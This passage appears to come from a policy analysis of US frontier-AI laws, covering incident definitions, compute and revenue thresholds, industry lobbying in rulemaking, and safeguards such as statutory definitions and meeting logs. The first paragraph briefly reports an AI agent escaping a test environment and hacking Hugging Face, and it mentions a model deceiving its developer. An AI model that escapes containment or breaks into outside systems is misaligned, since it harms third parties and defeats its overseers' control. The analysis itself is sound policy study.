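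The definition of a safety incident may make the biggest difference in practice. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, with no reported injuries. An escape like that would probably not count as a loss-of-control incident in New York, though it might count if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, loss of control is enough, but the developer could still dispute whether it lost control of the model or only of one test.

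All three state laws cover similar catastrophic risks. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives California's threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York uses the same definition. Nobody can measure in advance whether a model creates a "foreseeable and material" risk of reaching these thresholds.

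For cyberattacks and serious crimes, the definition also requires that the model act without "meaningful" human oversight. This could revive the main dispute over the automated decision rules. If an employee approves an AI agent's actions in batches of 500 without reading them, a developer could say that a person was supervising the agent. California's privacy rules at least list what a reviewer must know and do, but New York's law and the July federal text have no such test.

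Under the FRONTIER Act, outside assessors would check whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could justify a large risk by predicting enormous medical benefits, and it would usually know more than the assessor about both the risk and the benefits.

### Why numbers hold better, and how they fail

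New York's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is less open to dispute than a phrase like "substantial modification", but it still leaves some questions about which operations count. If a developer trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the law counts both and the model is in scope. If the developer instead uses the 4 × 10²⁵ operations to generate training examples with another model, the law doesn't make clear whether they count.

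Compute thresholds also go out of date. If developers halved the computation needed for the same capabilities each year, a model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would need 5 × 10²⁵ in two years, so an equally dangerous model could fall outside the law. The California Legislature foresaw this problem, writing in its findings for *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

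The July text of the FRONTIER Act would handle that case badly. The Under Secretary would have to consider efficiency gains when reviewing the threshold every two years but could only raise it, even though such gains are usually a reason to lower it. The power to raise the threshold would help if cheaper computing brought many harmless models into scope, but covering a newly dangerous small model would require an act of Congress.

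Thresholds based on money leave gaps as well. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion on AI but sold nothing isn't a "large" developer under New York's law or the July bill, since both require revenue.

### Where narrowing is likely

If Congress passes the July wording on substantial modifications, the Commerce Department's final criteria will probably cover fewer kinds of change than its first published draft. In the earlier rulemakings, definitions narrowed most where the agency had discretion and coverage was expensive, and both conditions would apply here. Developers will probably argue that they update models constantly and that reporting each update would delay security fixes. The department would find it hard to check how often they update models, because only the developers have that information. It would probably exempt a list of changes, much as California and Colorado exempted lists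 of tools. This prediction will be wrong if the final criteria cover at least as many kinds of change as the draft.

The first draft of the federal framework requirements will probably resemble what the largest developers already do. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to draft a rule, take comments and finish it, far less than the years the EPA spent on drafting alone. Officials with so little time would need existing text to work from, and the developers' published frameworks are the obvious choice. Most of the narrowing in New York City's rule was also already in its first draft. This prediction is wrong if the department's draft includes several major duties that no leading developer had already accepted. Even if it is right, the resemblance won't prove that companies lobbied for it, because a hurried agency might copy their frameworks without being asked.

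Requirements that can delay a release will be weakened more than requirements to report incidents, as happened in the European code. Developers are likely to oppose the MONITOR and SAFE bills by repeating their warnings about scarce evaluators and approval for every release, mostly in Congress and before any agency writes a rule. The first prediction would be wrong if Congress required approval before release without broad exceptions, or if it weakened incident reporting just as much.

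Smaller developers and trade groups, not the largest laboratories, will lead any campaign to raise the computing threshold. When the European Commission raised its lower threshold, small developers gained and frontier developers did not. In the United States, campaigners will probably argue that cheaper hardware has brought ordinary companies into scope. The department might well agree, since it could not lower the threshold. Two reviews without an increase would count against this prediction.

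New York is harder to predict. Businesses will almost certainly ask the new office to keep its rules close to California's, as the U.S. Chamber and CCIA did in Colorado, and Hochul has already accepted that argument once. The office's first rules are slightly more likely than not to add no major reporting duty beyond California's. But the legislature expressly invited the office to consider such duties, and Colorado chose a broader test even with California's text available.

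### Why frontier AI might turn out differently

The July bill's strictest category covers only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Few companies meet both thresholds, and each has a strong reason to take part in every stage of a rulemaking. They also have most of the evidence, because only they know how their unreleased models behave, how often tests fail and what a delay costs.

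Confidentiality may increase this advantage. New York exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law. From 2028, the public will get a yearly report with anonymous, combined information. There are good reasons for the exemption, since a detailed account of a security failure could help an attacker. But a consumer group that wants to comment on the definition of an incident won't be able to read the reports that show whether the definition works.

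Companies can also give legislators finished text. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers before *Politico* published it in October. Hashim considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In the earlier rulemakings, businesses similarly proposed specific words to delete or add, though not always successfully.

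Other conditions are less favorable to industry. AI companies don't all want the same thing, and federal research suggests that groups have more influence when they agree. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill while trade groups criticized it. This division may be smaller than it looks, because a company can support audits of whether it follows its own framework and still join its competitors in opposing a law that lets the government stop releases. Large developers may also favor some rules because smaller rivals would find them harder to follow.

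Safety organizations have more technical knowledge than the groups that usually oppose industry in rulemaking, and they seem to have influenced the FRONTIER Act already. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the sponsors' June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. After the July version came out, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, credited "substantial engagement and feedback" for the improvements. Her statement, reproduced by Capitol Releases, praised the narrower limits on state law and the strong auditing provisions. AVERI had a reason to favor a bill that requires audits, but the text did change in the direction the draft's critics wanted.

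Advocacy groups haven't won everything they asked for. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups urged senators to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Hashim, Irwin and Ford note that the SAFE bill would do this, but the revised FRONTIER Act would not.

Public attention has also pushed Congress toward stronger rules. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). CCIA has been arguing for a single national standard, citing its own estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. None of the three main bills currently overrides stronger state laws.

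Much of this attention may fade during a rulemaking, because the criteria for a substantial modification probably won't make news the way a hacking incident does. Yackee found that interest groups had less influence on federal rules when Congress was paying attention, so developers may do better once legislators have passed a law and turned to other issues. The July bill would also require a yearly review of the framework rules. Companies with permanent policy staff can take part every year, while a small nonprofit may manage only the first round.

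Attention to a rulemaking can also help those who want to cut the rules back. California's governor pressed for cuts in a prominent rulemaking, and a future president could more easily do the same to a Commerce Department rule because the department answers to the president.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

#### Definitions in the statute

Colorado provides the best evidence for defining a rule's scope in statute, because the department had to work within the legislature's broad definition whatever trade groups wanted. The statutory wording also has to be detailed. New York City's law left "substantially" undefined, which gave the agency room to narrow the law.

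Legislatures can narrow definitions too, as Colorado's did in 2026, so this safeguard only protects a broad definition that has already passed. It also makes outdated terms harder to fix. It would be sensible to define a safety incident in the statute, since its meaning shouldn't change with technology, and let an agency raise or lower the computing threshold. California's yearly recommendations are a weaker alternative, but they give legislators regular notice of outdated numbers.

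#### Logs of meetings

Researchers can study lobbying at the White House budget office largely because the office records its meetings, but the public comments don't include the early talks between the California governor's office and the privacy agency. The FRONTIER Act would use the ordinary federal rulemaking procedure, which doesn't itself require agencies to log such meetings.

There is little evidence that meeting logs reduce influence. Rules changed more when businesses lobbied the budget office, even though it disclosed the meetings. Logs are still worth having because they are cheap and make it possible to test claims about early lobbying. For that, they would have to start when drafting starts, rather than when the agency publishes its proposal, and include the documents that companies hand over.

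#### Published redlines with reasons

California's redlined drafts show every cut to the ADMT rules, but the agency's explanations were sometimes unhelpful, as with the profiling clause. The European chairs' notes were more useful because they sometimes named who had objected.

Neither practice prevented narrowing, but both let other groups answer an argument while there is still time. Some did so successfully in Europe, where the final code restored part of the outside testing that an earlier draft had weakened. An agency could get more of this benefit by publishing its first internal draft. Colorado also helped by publishing two competing standards, which let everyone see exactly what was in dispute.

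#### Funded public-interest expertise

Researchers have found that public interest groups stay out of many rulemakings, and paying independent experts to take part would address that problem. But the researchers didn't test whether funding would change a rule. Consumer groups sent California detailed comments and still lost on the main definition, so expertise is probably not enough when elected officials want the opposite. It might matter more on obscure questions, such as how to count training computation, where an agency may hear from nobody else. The funding would need to be free of conditions set by the developers or the agency.

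The July bill would also rely on outside expertise through licensed assessors, who would have to be independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. But the industry would comment on the licensing rules, and weak independence requirements in those rules could undermine every later assessment.

#### Technical staff inside the agency

An agency with its own engineers can check what a company tells it. The evidence for this is indirect. The EPA has depended on industry for technical explanations, and New York City's enforcers missed problems that state auditors found. No study in this literature compares similar agencies with and without technical staff. Technical staff alone also wouldn't have protected California's board from political pressure.

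New York's new office at least has a source of money, because large developers must pay its costs in proportionate shares. It may therefore be able to hire people without competing for the state's general funds. The SAFE bill would go further by placing evaluators inside AI companies, where they would see unreleased models for themselves. Those evaluators might also come to share the companies' outlook or leave to work for them, so the government would need to rotate them and restrict such moves.

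Even a well-funded agency could fail if it has to write rules before it can hire the right staff. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to write its most important rules within 180 days, probably before a new office could hire many specialists. The SAFE bill would allow 18 months for most measures, which leaves more time for hiring but is a long wait in a fast-moving field. Congress could avoid some of this tradeoff by writing temporary definitions into the law and letting the agency replace them once it had the staff to judge what companies told it.
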